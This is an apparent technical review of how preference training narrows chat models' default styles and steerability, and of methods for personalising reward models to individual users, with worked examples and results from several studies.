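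A company could run a cleaner test on its own model. It would draw a random sample of users, take requests they had actually sent, and show them two answers with the same content, one with a list and one without. It would randomise the order, allow ties, and repeat some pairs days later. It could then compare the users' choices with three other numbers. These hypothetical results show how, with β at 0.1:

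| Users who choose the list | Reward model's predicted share | Lists before preference training | Lists after | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% | over 99% | Majority taste, amplified |
| 40% | 75% | 50% | over 99% | Error in the reward model |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% | Examples the model imitated earlier |

The second column should use the Bradley–Terry probability for each pair, not just the winner, so that a negligible lead doesn't count as a strong preference.

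An even split among users could mean that they are indifferent, and so little harmed by the model's habit, or that they form two stable groups, one of which the model serves poorly. The repeated pairs would show which is true.

Keeping the content fixed is easier for some features than for others. Bold type can be removed without changing a word, but turning a list into prose usually adds connecting words that explain how the points relate, and a longer answer almost always makes extra claims. Sycophancy needs a different standard, because a preference for being told that a false belief is true would not be legitimate even if 80% of users in this test showed it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, as these users would.

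## Whether a model can still adopt a style it was trained away from

As with small talk, a default that users dislike does them little harm if one request reliably changes it. Suppose one of the 20 people who want short answers asks 20 questions in a conversation. If the assistant starts with long answers but obeys a request for short ones, this person can object after the first answer and get the other 19 in the right style. If the assistant instead drew styles in proportion to the votes and ignored requests, this person would get about four short answers. With the overridable default, the other 80 people also never have to see a short answer.

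Steerability loss takes that remedy away, and experiments by Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided training can cause it along with default collapse.

### Training models towards one side

The experiments use 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers from opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, giving 12 runs per set-up. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

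They then measured three things on questions left out of training. The default is how often the model favours the trained side when the prompt mentions neither. For steerability, the prompt describes one side as a principle and insists that the model follow it, and a question counts only if the model obeys for both sides. For recognition, the prompt asks which of the two answers fits a stated principle, and again the model must be right for both. These are the averages for Llama 3.1, with a last column for a repair described below:

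| Measure | Before | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions in free text (1–7) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The effect also spread to new topics. The researchers kept all questions about work and family out of training, but the final models still favoured the trained side 99% of the time on those questions and were steerable on 1% of them.

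The last row shows a smaller loss in free-text replies. The researchers removed the answer options, asked for a few sentences, and had a language model rate how well each reply matched the requested side, with 4 as neutral. Replies to instructions to argue against the trained side scored 6.3 before training and 5.1 after it. So models that picked the wrong option almost every time could still, on average, argue for the requested side in their own words. People mostly use chatbots in free text, so this smaller loss is the better guide to what they would notice.

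### Weaker penalties and noisier labels

Dierking and colleagues also define β as the inverse of the β used here, so this report gives their values as 1/β. With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every setting. Steerability fell below 25% at β = 0.05 but stayed above 80% at β = 2, so the β = 2 models still largely followed style instructions despite their one-sided default.

The RLHF results are less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, the models favoured the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, about the same as before training, and on 92% at β = 0.001. But in free text, steerability fell with longer training, not with weaker penalties. The models trained at β = 0.1 ended at 4.3 on the seven-point scale, below the 5.4 of those trained at β = 0.001. The multiple-choice figures are also less reliable for RLHF than for fine-tuning, because the trained models gave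 the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13% to 41% on average and so would seldom have written either one.

To simulate disagreement between raters, they reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. The reward models still scored the majority's side higher on 83% to 100% of new questions. At β = 0.001, the default collapsed about as far as it did with unanimous labels (93% against 92%), so the reversed labels had almost no effect on it, much as the amplification formula predicts for a small β. With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70%. Each question had a single label, and the reward model learned a general rule from many of them.

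### Failing to recognise a view, or refusing to express it

A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the requested answer, and they conclude that refusal explains only a small share of the loss.

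They then trained the collapsed Llama models further on recognition questions alone. They never asked the models to adopt a view during this training, yet steerability rose from 0.9% to 95% while the default stayed at 90%. This result is attractive for a company, which could keep the default that most users like and still restore the alternatives.

It is less clear whether the models had lost the ability to recognise a view. A model that guessed independently for each side would pass the recognition test on about 25% of questions. The trained models passed on 11%, which means they often gave the same answer whichever principle the prompt described. The recognition test also has nearly the same layout as the training questions, with a situation followed by two answers. Training may have taught the models to pick one kind of answer whenever a question has that layout, and recognition training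 may have undone this. This would also explain why the same models did much better in free text. The researchers caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

A second experiment fits the recognition account poorly. It used American survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, and trained Llama models towards one group's answers. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, so the repair works here too, even though a loss of recognition can't have caused the decline.

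### Stance-distribution matching

Recognition training leaves the default one-sided. For companies that want a mixed default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a third term to the RLHF objective:

maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·KL(p_π ‖ q)

Here q is the mix of perspectives that the developer wants, p_π is the mix in the model's answers, and λ sets how strongly training penalises the difference. At the optimum, each perspective s appears with probability

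p(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) · q(s)^(λ/(β+λ))

where p_RLHF is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Take the 80/20 votes on long and short answers, with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1. Ordinary RLHF gives the short answer about once in a million times. With a target of 80/20, its share rises to 7% at λ = 1 and 18% at λ = 10.

They also prove that the new term changes only how often each perspective appears. Within each perspective, the model favors the same answers as under ordinary RLHF. Unlike matching vote shares directly, this method need not reproduce raters' mistakes. If a judge can label answers as short or long, the developer can set the share of short answers while the reward determines which short answers the model favors.

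One language model selects the prompts the target applies to, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale. Two trial runs each rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target mix for another dimension. The rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of defaults in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, respectively, so the mix moved closer to the target but didn't reach it.

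The working version matches the mix across all relevant prompts combined, not on each prompt. A model could meet an 80/20 target by always answering recipe questions briefly and everything else at length, which would not help someone who wants short answers about history. The trials also did not check whether the models remained steerable. For style, preserving steerability seems more valuable than matching the mix, because users can ask for the style they want.

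### How much of this carries over to style

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training in these experiments one-sided, and they don't present it as representative of commercial training. Each set-up had one run per dimension and side, so the experiments don't show how much results vary by chance. Ordinary training also contains many requests such as "in two sentences, please", and raters presumably prefer answers that comply, which directly rewards steerability. GPT-4.1 mini was a finished commercial model when the experiment began, and it was highly steerable on these value questions, so ordinary training had evidently not destroyed that ability.

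Simple styles should also be easier for a model to keep than values. Only a badly damaged model would be unable to tell which of two answers is shorter. "Direct but not rude" is harder to recognise, so I expect any loss to show up there first, though the value experiments can't confirm this.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the released chat versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen on the related ability to pick up a person's or a source's pattern from examples. A user relies on this ability when pasting in old emails and asking for a new one in the same style. The chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On tests of general ability that also supplied examples, it was less accurate in only 2 of 24, so the chat models had not become worse at using examples in general. But most of the tasks involved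 predicting things like survey answers, and the comparison covers all training after pretraining, not just preference training.

The proposed remedy starts from the base model. Each training text contains a description of a task and then many outputs from the same person or source in random order, and the model learns to predict each output from the ones before it. The first outputs could come from many different sources, so the model has to start with a broad range of predictions and narrow it as examples arrive. On tasks from new sources, the trained model was as accurate as the base model in 10 of 15 comparisons, more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 2, so the method mostly preserves an ability that the base model already had. It didn't clearly improve on the ordinary chat version at predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, scoring 39% against 45% for Gemma and 51% against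 46% for Qwen. It also doesn't train the model to hold a conversation, so a company would still have to combine it with chat training.

### Requests for unusual combinations

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that steering succeeds only if the model is faithful to the stated condition. For example, an assistant that responds to "be blunt" with insults has changed its style, but not in the way the user asked.

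Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this kind of fidelity by asking models to rewrite texts with changes to reading difficulty, formality, length or variety of vocabulary. They then calculated the distance between the requested result and the actual one. A perfect rewrite has an error of zero, and choosing levels at random gives 0.77. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.45, largely because it changed things the user had not mentioned. For example, when asked to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal.

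Such side effects matter most to people with unusual tastes. The error was 0.40 when a request raised or lowered difficulty and formality together, and 0.54 when it raised one and lowered the other. Someone who wants expert explanations in casual language is making the second kind of request. More detailed prompts did little to remove the side effects. Picking the best of several attempts worked better, and the best of four from the small Llama 3.1 8B beat a single attempt by any model tested. The models could therefore still produce the wanted answers, but rarely did.

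The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model directly for keeping errors small. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the 8B model's average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, better than the best of 128 attempts without this training. They also report that the gap in side effects between usual and unusual combinations almost vanished, but this was mostly because side effects got worse for usual combinations (0.22 to 0.32) while barely changing for unusual ones (0.33 to 0.32). Before training, though, the model had sometimes just copied the text, which avoids side effects.

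None of this shows that preference training caused the difficulty. Hard texts written by people are usually formal too, so a model could learn to associate difficulty with formality during pretraining.

### Keeping a style over a long conversation

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) ran the test of style closest to the value experiments. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to ask DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for either a cold, machine-like manner or a sarcastic one. Each model answered the same scripted 100-turn conversations with and without the instruction. A language model scored the replies for features such as empathy and rudeness.

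DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini all adopted both the cold and the sarcastic style at first. Late in the conversations, cold replies were still 72% to 85% as far from the model's default as they had been early on. Sarcastic replies kept only about 40% of their early distance in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, but 96% in Gemini. The models drifted back toward their defaults more in conversations about money, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

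Reani and colleagues call the fading of the cold style "affective default lock-in", which is a strong term for a style that mostly survived 100 turns. The scoring may also have exaggerated the drift. The judge scored each reply after seeing human-rated examples from the same style and stage of the conversation, so milder ratings on the late examples could have lowered the scores of late replies. Gemini's sarcasm stayed steady, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Reani and colleagues attribute the drift to the companies' alignment training, but they tested no base models, which might drift just as much.

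Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested a wider range of requests. They collected 1,446 instructions about style, wording, format and length from real chats, such as being snarky or avoiding pronouns. They kept only those that models rarely satisfy unasked, so the set is a good test of whether a model can depart from its default. However, they also dropped instructions that the judging models often disagreed on, which probably removed some of the subtler requests about tone.

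Across 11 models, accuracy with a single instruction fell by 26% between the first turn and the fiftieth. With three instructions from the start, it fell by 38%. When the simulated user added the three one at a time, it fell by 63%, partly because those conversations began with only one instruction. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with one instruction, but 25% with three from the start and 40% when they were added one at a time. Ten of the 11 were open-weight models, some of them very small, so the averages probably understate what the leading assistants can do.

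A model sometimes loses a requested style because the instruction has dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), this happened to Llama 3 8B at turn 36. Repeating the instruction preserved the style but filled the window by turn 23. Newer models have much larger windows, which postpones the problem.

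Models also drift from instructions that are still in context. In one of the tests by Canaverde and colleagues, the user had stated every active instruction within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that voice assistants stop using a requested speaking style after several turns, even though they can repeat the request correctly when asked. Putting the request in the system message did not help. In these cases the model has the information but doesn't act on it, so recognition training is unlikely to fix the problem.

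Developers can make a style last by changing the model's weights or its internal state. Editing the weights of Llama 3 8B kept its style in place indefinitely. *DIAL* (2026) adjusts the model's internal state at every word or word fragment. After ten turns, its score for producing a requested attribute was 0.75, compared with 0.16 without steering and 0.12 for a version that took the request from the first message. Including earlier conversation turns in its training kept the score above 1.3 throughout. Users of a commercial chatbot can't make these changes themselves, but the company could offer them as a setting.

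### The burden of asking

Even with a perfectly steerable model, the 20 people who want short answers have to suspect that the assistant can answer differently, describe what they want, and ask for it, while the other 80 don't. Brevity is easy to describe, but a person who finds the assistant's warmth patronising may only know that they dislike talking to it. Someone writing in a second language may also find the request harder to phrase.

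Users may also have to repeat their requests. In tests by Canaverde and colleagues, replacing an old instruction with a new one brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, but accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start. Restating the same request would probably restore accuracy too. If each request lasts ten turns, a 50-turn conversation needs five. Users can avoid retyping the request by saving it as an instruction, provided the model keeps following it.

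None of these experiments measured the burden, because they all used scripted or simulated requests. A company could also misjudge the burden if it counts how often users ask for shorter answers, because those who put up with long answers, or leave, would look satisfied. It would learn more by showing a randomly chosen group of users a switch for short answers and counting how many turn it on and leave it on.

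## Learning each user's preferences from their feedback

A setting for short answers helps only people who know what they want to change. An assistant could instead learn a user's preferences from the answers they have chosen. To do this, a company has to record who made each choice and use that record both to score answers and to generate them.

The methods differ mainly in how much each user's model borrows from everyone else's.

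### A separate reward model for each user

The simplest method fits the Bradley–Terry model to one person's comparisons and ignores all the others:

P(A ≻ B | x, user i) = 1 / [1 + exp(r_i(x, B) − r_i(x, A))]

Each user i has their own scores r_i, so the 80 who want long answers can't outvote the 20 who want short ones. But each reward model has to learn everything from one person's choices, including what makes an answer clear and correct.

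*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between a pooled reward model and a separate one for each user as a trade-off between bias and variance. A pooled model is biased towards the average taste, while a separate model has little data, so its scores depend heavily on which comparisons the user happened to make. A company can compromise by sorting users into a few groups and training one reward model per group, as the first stage of MaxMin-RLHF does.

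### A learned code added to a shared model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, keep a single chat model and learn a code for each user. The code is a block of numbers that the model receives before the request, as if it were a few extra words. In the simplest version of their method, P-RLHF, the code for user i is

e_i = e_0 + o_i

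where e_0 is common to everybody and o_i is the user's own offset. A new user gets e_0 alone. In another version, each code is a weighted blend of a small set of learned codes, which leaves fewer numbers to learn per person.

Training applies DPO to every comparison in two ways:

loss = α · (DPO loss with code e_i) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with code e_0)

The part with e_i teaches the model what this user likes, and the part with e_0 gives it a sensible default for users it doesn't know. α, which is between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

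Li and colleagues tested this on ten raters of Reddit summaries, replacing their real votes so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success because a person who always picks the shorter text should like an empty one best, and the model could not have copied empty summaries from the training data, which contained none.

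The model did learn the minority's preference from votes alone. But a model trained this way could go too far, because comparisons show which direction a user prefers but not where to stop. Someone who always picks 50 words over 350 may not want answers much shorter than 50. To find the limit, a company needs some pairs in which the shorter answer is too short.

### A hidden variable inferred from a few choices

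An offset exists only for people whose votes were in the training data. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace it with a hidden variable z that a model can infer for anyone. A small network called an encoder reads several comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over z. The reward model then uses z when it scores answers:

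P(A ≻ B | x, z) = exp(r(x, A, z)) / [exp(r(x, A, z)) + exp(r(x, B, z))]

In one illustration, some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones. A pooled model trained on an even split of these preferences gives both kinds of answer the same score, but a few choices by one user are enough to show which kind that user prefers.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together:

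maximise  E[log P(observed choice | x, z)] − KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution for this user, and p is the prior distribution for a user who has given no feedback. This KL term keeps q close to p unless the user's choices provide good evidence for a different distribution. It does not involve the chat model's reference model.

Because q is a distribution, it also shows how uncertain the model is, so the company can ask the user about the pair of answers that would reduce that uncertainty most. The chat model also receives z during reinforcement learning, which lets it write different answers for different users instead of only scoring answers differently.

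### A user-specific mix of shared components

Park and colleagues assume that everyone's scores come from the same few components, which each person weights differently:

r_i(x, y) = θ_i1 · ψ_1(x, y) + θ_i2 · ψ_2(x, y) + …

The components ψ are learned from all users' comparisons, and the weights θ_i belong to user i.

Suppose there are two components, clarity and brevity. Most users give clarity a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −0.5, so they mildly dislike short answers. A user who prefers short answers gives clarity the same weight but brevity a weight of 3.

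| Answer | Clarity | Brevity | Score for most users | Score for the short-answer user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Short | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |

The long answer leads by 1.5 points for most users, but the short one leads by 2 points for the short-answer user, so they pick it 88% of the time. This user still benefits from everyone's votes about clarity. If the short answer's clarity fell to 0.4, it would score 3.8 and lose to the long one, even for this user.

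For a new user, the company keeps the components fixed and estimates only the weights. Suppose it already knows that this user's weight on clarity is 2, and the user picks the short answer in nine out of ten pairs like this one. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2 points, fits these choices. In the table, the gap equals the weight on brevity minus 1, so the estimated weight is 3.2, close to the true value of 3.

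Park and colleagues give an error bound with two main parts. The error in the components shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows. The error in a user's weights depends on that user's own comparisons and grows with the number of components. Learning two weights for a person therefore takes far fewer of their comparisons than learning a whole reward model. However, the theory assumes that users' weights differ in every direction. If hardly anyone in the data cares about brevity, the comparisons may not reveal it as a component.

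### Group preference optimization

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, train a small extra network to predict preferences from examples. The method, GPO, first turns each request and answer into an embedding x_j, paired with a number y_j for how much a group likes that answer. A "group" can be a single person. Each training step picks a group at random, splits its n examples into m that the network may see and n − m that it must predict, and adjusts the network to maximise

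Σ log p(y_j | x_1 … x_n, y_1 … y_m), summed over the examples j = m + 1 to n

Many such steps with different groups train the network to infer preferences from a few examples. The company then gives the network a new user's examples without retraining anything.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys. It beat the best alternative by 7.1% on average for 22 American demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries. These tests did not measure style, though a preference for short answers may be easier to infer than a set of political opinions.

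### Past choices placed in the prompt

A company can avoid building new systems by putting a user's past comparisons in the prompt, labelling the chosen and rejected answers, and asking a model to judge the next pair. It can also have a model summarise the comparisons in a sentence or two, such as "prefers short answers without headings".

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a serious weakness in the first approach. They trained small reward models to use past comparisons, then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the prompt. The swapped labels describe a user with the opposite taste, yet 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the comparisons, which raised accuracy on one dataset's training examples from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on cues other than the labels, such as which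 questions the person had asked before.

Their own method, P-TTT, writes the comparisons into a small part of the model's weights, W, which it adjusts separately for each user:

W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η sets the step size. In a simplified analysis, a new answer's score rises if it resembles answers the user chose and falls if it resembles answers they rejected. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels exactly reverses the adjustment in this analysis, and in practice it changed 78% of the correct predictions.

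On three sets of simulated users, P-TTT with a small Qwen model correctly predicted 75%, 64% and 61% of choices. Putting past choices in the prompt gave 53%, 60% and 51%, and a pooled model gave 50%, 58% and 49%. GPO, the hidden-variable method and written summaries all scored within about three points of the pooled model. These reward models had only 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and a larger model may use labels in its prompt more reliably.

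### Eight methods on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* compares most of these methods on the three datasets where it measured the room for personalisation. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly with the largest training sets. The last column shows the result for user 8 in Personal-LLM alone, the simulated user who agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time.

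| Method | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 51 | 65 | 40 |
| Pooled reward model | 74 | 49 | 64 | 35 |
| User's ID number in the prompt | 72 | 50 | 61 | 36 |
| Three past choices in the prompt | 51 | 48 | 49 | 60 |
| Separate reward models | 86 | 80 | 62 | 71 |
| Learned user code | 88 | 86 | 68 | 57 |
| Hidden variable | 74 | 62 | 64 | 35 |
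| GPO | 81 | 51 | 59 | 81 |

The pooled model predicts user 8's preferences worse than chance. GPO and separate reward models largely recover them. A learned user code has the best average on all three datasets, but it predicts user 8's preferences only slightly better than chance.

GPO succeeded with user 8, but it correctly predicted the preferences of two of the other seven users only 46% and 49% of the time. It also did no better than guessing on P-SOUPS. Wang and colleagues, using much smaller models, measured its accuracy at only 50% on their own version of Personal-LLM. A company therefore could not safely choose a method from one published ranking.

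The hidden-variable method matches the pooled model to two decimal places for all eight users. That would happen if the reward model had learned to ignore the hidden variable, z, which is a common failure with this kind of training. If so, the result shows that the method is hard to train, but not much about how well it could perform when training succeeds. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10–25% over earlier methods in their own tests.

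### What 30 comparisons can teach

*When Personalization Meets Reality* also tested users who were not in the training data. With 30 comparisons from a new simulated user, GPO predicted 83% of their choices. With 100 or 300, it predicted 85%, the same as separate reward models trained on each user's full data. The pooled model reached 74%. Training it further on the new user's comparisons lowered this to between 71% and 73%, and using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%.

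Thirty comparisons is still a lot to ask of each user. In the Chatbot Arena release discussed earlier, fewer than 1% of users cast even 25 votes. The simulated users also never make mistakes. By a standard measure from information theory, a choice that is wrong one time in five carries only about 28% as much information as an error-free one, so it would take roughly 100 comparisons with that error rate to match 30 error-free ones.

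The new users may also have been unusually easy to recognise. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, who created the dataset, build simulated users by mixing existing reward models:

R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y)

This has the same form as Park and colleagues' mix of shared components. If the new users were blends of reward models the network had already seen, the network only had to find the proportions. But a real person can have a taste that no earlier user shared.

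### Why sharing can pull rare users back towards the majority

For user 8, the learned code did 14 points worse than a separate reward model, though it improved predictions for most other users. The clarity and brevity example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the company knows the components and needs to estimate only a new user's weight on brevity. The weight is −0.5 for 80% of users and 3 for the 20% who prefer short answers. A common approach starts everyone at the average weight, 0.2, and penalises estimates for moving away from it. The penalty is strict if users' weights are generally close together and lenient if they are spread out. If only 2% of users prefer short answers, the average falls to −0.43 and the penalty becomes much stricter, because nearly all users have the same weight.

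The table shows the model's predicted chance that a user who picks the short answer every time will pick it again. This chance should be 88%.

| Short answers picked so far | Short-answer users are 20% | Short-answer users are 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 53% | 22% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 5 | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 86% | 46% |

The short answer comes out ahead after one choice by a user in the larger minority, but only after twelve by a user in the smaller one. Optimisation then exaggerates the error. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, a chat model trained on these scores would give a user in the smaller minority a short answer only about once in 600 replies, even after the user had consistently chosen short answers five times.

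This caution is reasonable on average, because when 98% of users like long answers, an apparent exception is often a mistake. But users who really are exceptions have to supply far more evidence than anyone else. The KL term in the hidden-variable method can have the same effect.

A better description of the population would reduce the delay. If the model correctly divided users into exactly two kinds, it would put the short answer ahead after three choices, even with a 2% minority, because a short-answer user is nearly five times as likely as anybody else to choose the short answer. But the company would first have to find such a small group in its data, and training on everyone's comparisons makes this harder. That training favours components that explain many votes, so a trait that matters to one user in fifty may never become a component, in which case no choice of weights can express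 that user's taste.

Separate reward models avoid this pull. On P-SOUPS, they predicted 74% of choices with 1,000 training samples, compared with 55% for the learned user code. With 10,000 samples, the code was more accurate, at 83% compared with 79%. GPO's result for user 8 suggests that sharing data need not harm a rare user, at least when that user has supplied many examples.

### Simulated users and real ones

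The best method beat the pooled model by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS and 14 on Personal-LLM. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human raters, it beat the pooled model by 4 points and an existing reward model, used without further training, by only 3. Separate reward models did slightly worse than the pooled one.

The simulated users are designed to disagree. P-SOUPS pairs each preference with its opposite. Zollo and colleagues collected answers of similarly high quality so that their reward models would rank the answers differently. A single answer wins a majority of the simulated users' votes on only about half of the requests. They don't claim to depict human behaviour accurately and offer the simulated users as a way to test methods. That is a fair purpose, but a gain measured on simulated users can't be assumed to be the same size for real people.

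Perfect consistency inflates the gains too. If a user chooses against their real preference with probability e, a model that is right about the preference with probability a predicts their recorded choices with probability

e + (1 − 2e) · a

An error rate of 20% therefore shrinks every gain to 60% of its size. The 37-point gain on P-SOUPS would fall to 22, and the 14-point gain on Personal-LLM to about 8, even if the models learned equally well from noisier votes. Since 8 is still twice the gain on TL;DR, noise probably doesn't fully explain why the TL;DR gain is so small. The five TL;DR raters also mostly agreed with the majority, which left little for any method to personalise.

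Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) found similar results with more raters from the same project. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, they learned a code for each of 21 raters, sorted the raters into two groups by the similarity of their codes, and trained a reward model for each group. The group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for a single pooled model.

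These gains are tiny, but the test was very unlikely to detect large ones. Shashidhar and colleagues used an old model with 1.3 billion parameters that had barely learned the task, whereas the pooled model in *When Personalization Meets Reality* reached 64% on the same kind of data. They also compared each group's result with the pooled result for all 21 raters, so a group may show a gain because it was easier to predict. They call the work preliminary.

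P-RLHF, which Li and colleagues trained on PRISM, had more encouraging results on data from real people. They compared it with ordinary DPO on 76 requests from 20 people. Both models received each person's description of themselves and their preferences, and GPT-4o played the user and chose between the answers. P-RLHF won 62% to 66% of the comparisons, depending on how it built the codes.

Those percentages count a tie as a win for both sides, so a method can score above 50% without winning more often than it loses. Ten of the 20 people were absent from the training data and had no code of their own, so any advantage for them must have come from something other than their votes. When the researchers withheld the written descriptions and relied on the codes alone, P-RLHF won 51% of comparisons for the same 20 people and 65% for a larger sample of 70. The codes may well capture something real,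 but GPT-4o's estimate of which answer a person would prefer is a weak substitute for asking that person.

### The cost in safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on an individual's preferences can make it worse at tasks it previously did well. *When Personalization Meets Reality* started with a reward model that picked the better answer on 92% of safety tests and 84% of reasoning tests, then trained it on users' choices. The paper reports losses of up to 20%, which it calls a "personalization tax".

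The name is misleading, because the pooled model lost more than the separate models did:

| Training data | Pooled: safety | Separate: safety | Pooled: reasoning | Separate: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

So most of the damage seems to come from further training on these particular votes, whether or not the model is told who cast them. A model learns little about safety from votes about expertise and tone, and it can forget behaviour that training no longer reinforces. Conflicting votes may make this worse for the pooled model, which must fit them all with one set of scores.

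Companies still face a risk, because a model fitted to a user who likes confident, unhedged answers might leave out a necessary warning. As a precaution, a company could let the user's code affect only the style part of the score, and judge safety and correctness with a shared model that the code can't change. But style and content are hard to separate, as they are when matching vote shares.

### Following a profile that the user has stated

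A reward model has to infer a user's preferences and then apply them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested only the second step by giving models a complete profile of each simulated user. Each profile contained about 200 statements of values, drawn from a real respondent to the World Values Survey, and four statements about style, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Six reward models and language-model judges then chose between two answers.

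With the full profile, the best model chose correctly just under 75% of the time. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy rose above 99%. The models could apply a preference but often failed to pick it out from a long list.

The 99% needs some discounting because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, a strong model, made no mistakes with the relevant statements, which guaranteed an easy task. The 75% covers both style and values, and most of the pairs depended on values. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their style, the models favoured style by 33 percentage points on average. This is a problem for anyone who cares more about what an assistant says than how it says it, but it suggests that a stated style is one of the easier things for a reward model to follow.

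Without a profile, five of the six models preferred the more verbose answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the concise one. The models therefore start from different biases when given a profile that specifies brevity.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from real people, each with a list of points the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. None of the tested reward models picked the answer that covered the points more than 75.9% of the time in any subject area.

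Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers, got that top score without any information about the user. A model can do fairly well here without personalising, partly because answers that cover what one person wants are often better for everyone. Human checkers rated the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. The best personalised reward models, GPO and the hidden-variable method, scored between 58% and 68%, compared with 58% to 61% for a standard reward model built on the same base model. However, the test had only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several questions.

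The format of the user's history also mattered. Pasting earlier questions into the prompt made reward models less accurate. When another model first turned the history into a short list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded what it was without any history. Ma and colleagues studied preferences about content, but a similar step could work for style, turning 50 past choices into "short, no headings, blunt". The user could read and correct that summary, which they couldn't do with a list of numbers.

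### Choosing among several drafts

A company can also leave the chat model unchanged, have it write several drafts, and show the user the one that suits them best. This works only if at least one draft suits the user, and Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that one usually does. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write many drafts for each request, on nine datasets that include a reference text by the user. The best draft, measured by its overlap with the user's text, kept improving as the number of drafts grew. General reward models selected drafts that captured only a small part of this improvement.

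Some of that improvement is luck, because the closest of 50 drafts would overlap more with the user's text than the closest of five even if the model knew nothing about the user. But the researchers' method shows that at least part of the improvement is usable. They trained a very small network, with 1 to 30 million parameters, to predict the overlap from the chat model's internal state and the user's history. Without seeing the user's own text for the request, the network chose better drafts than four general reward models on all nine datasets.

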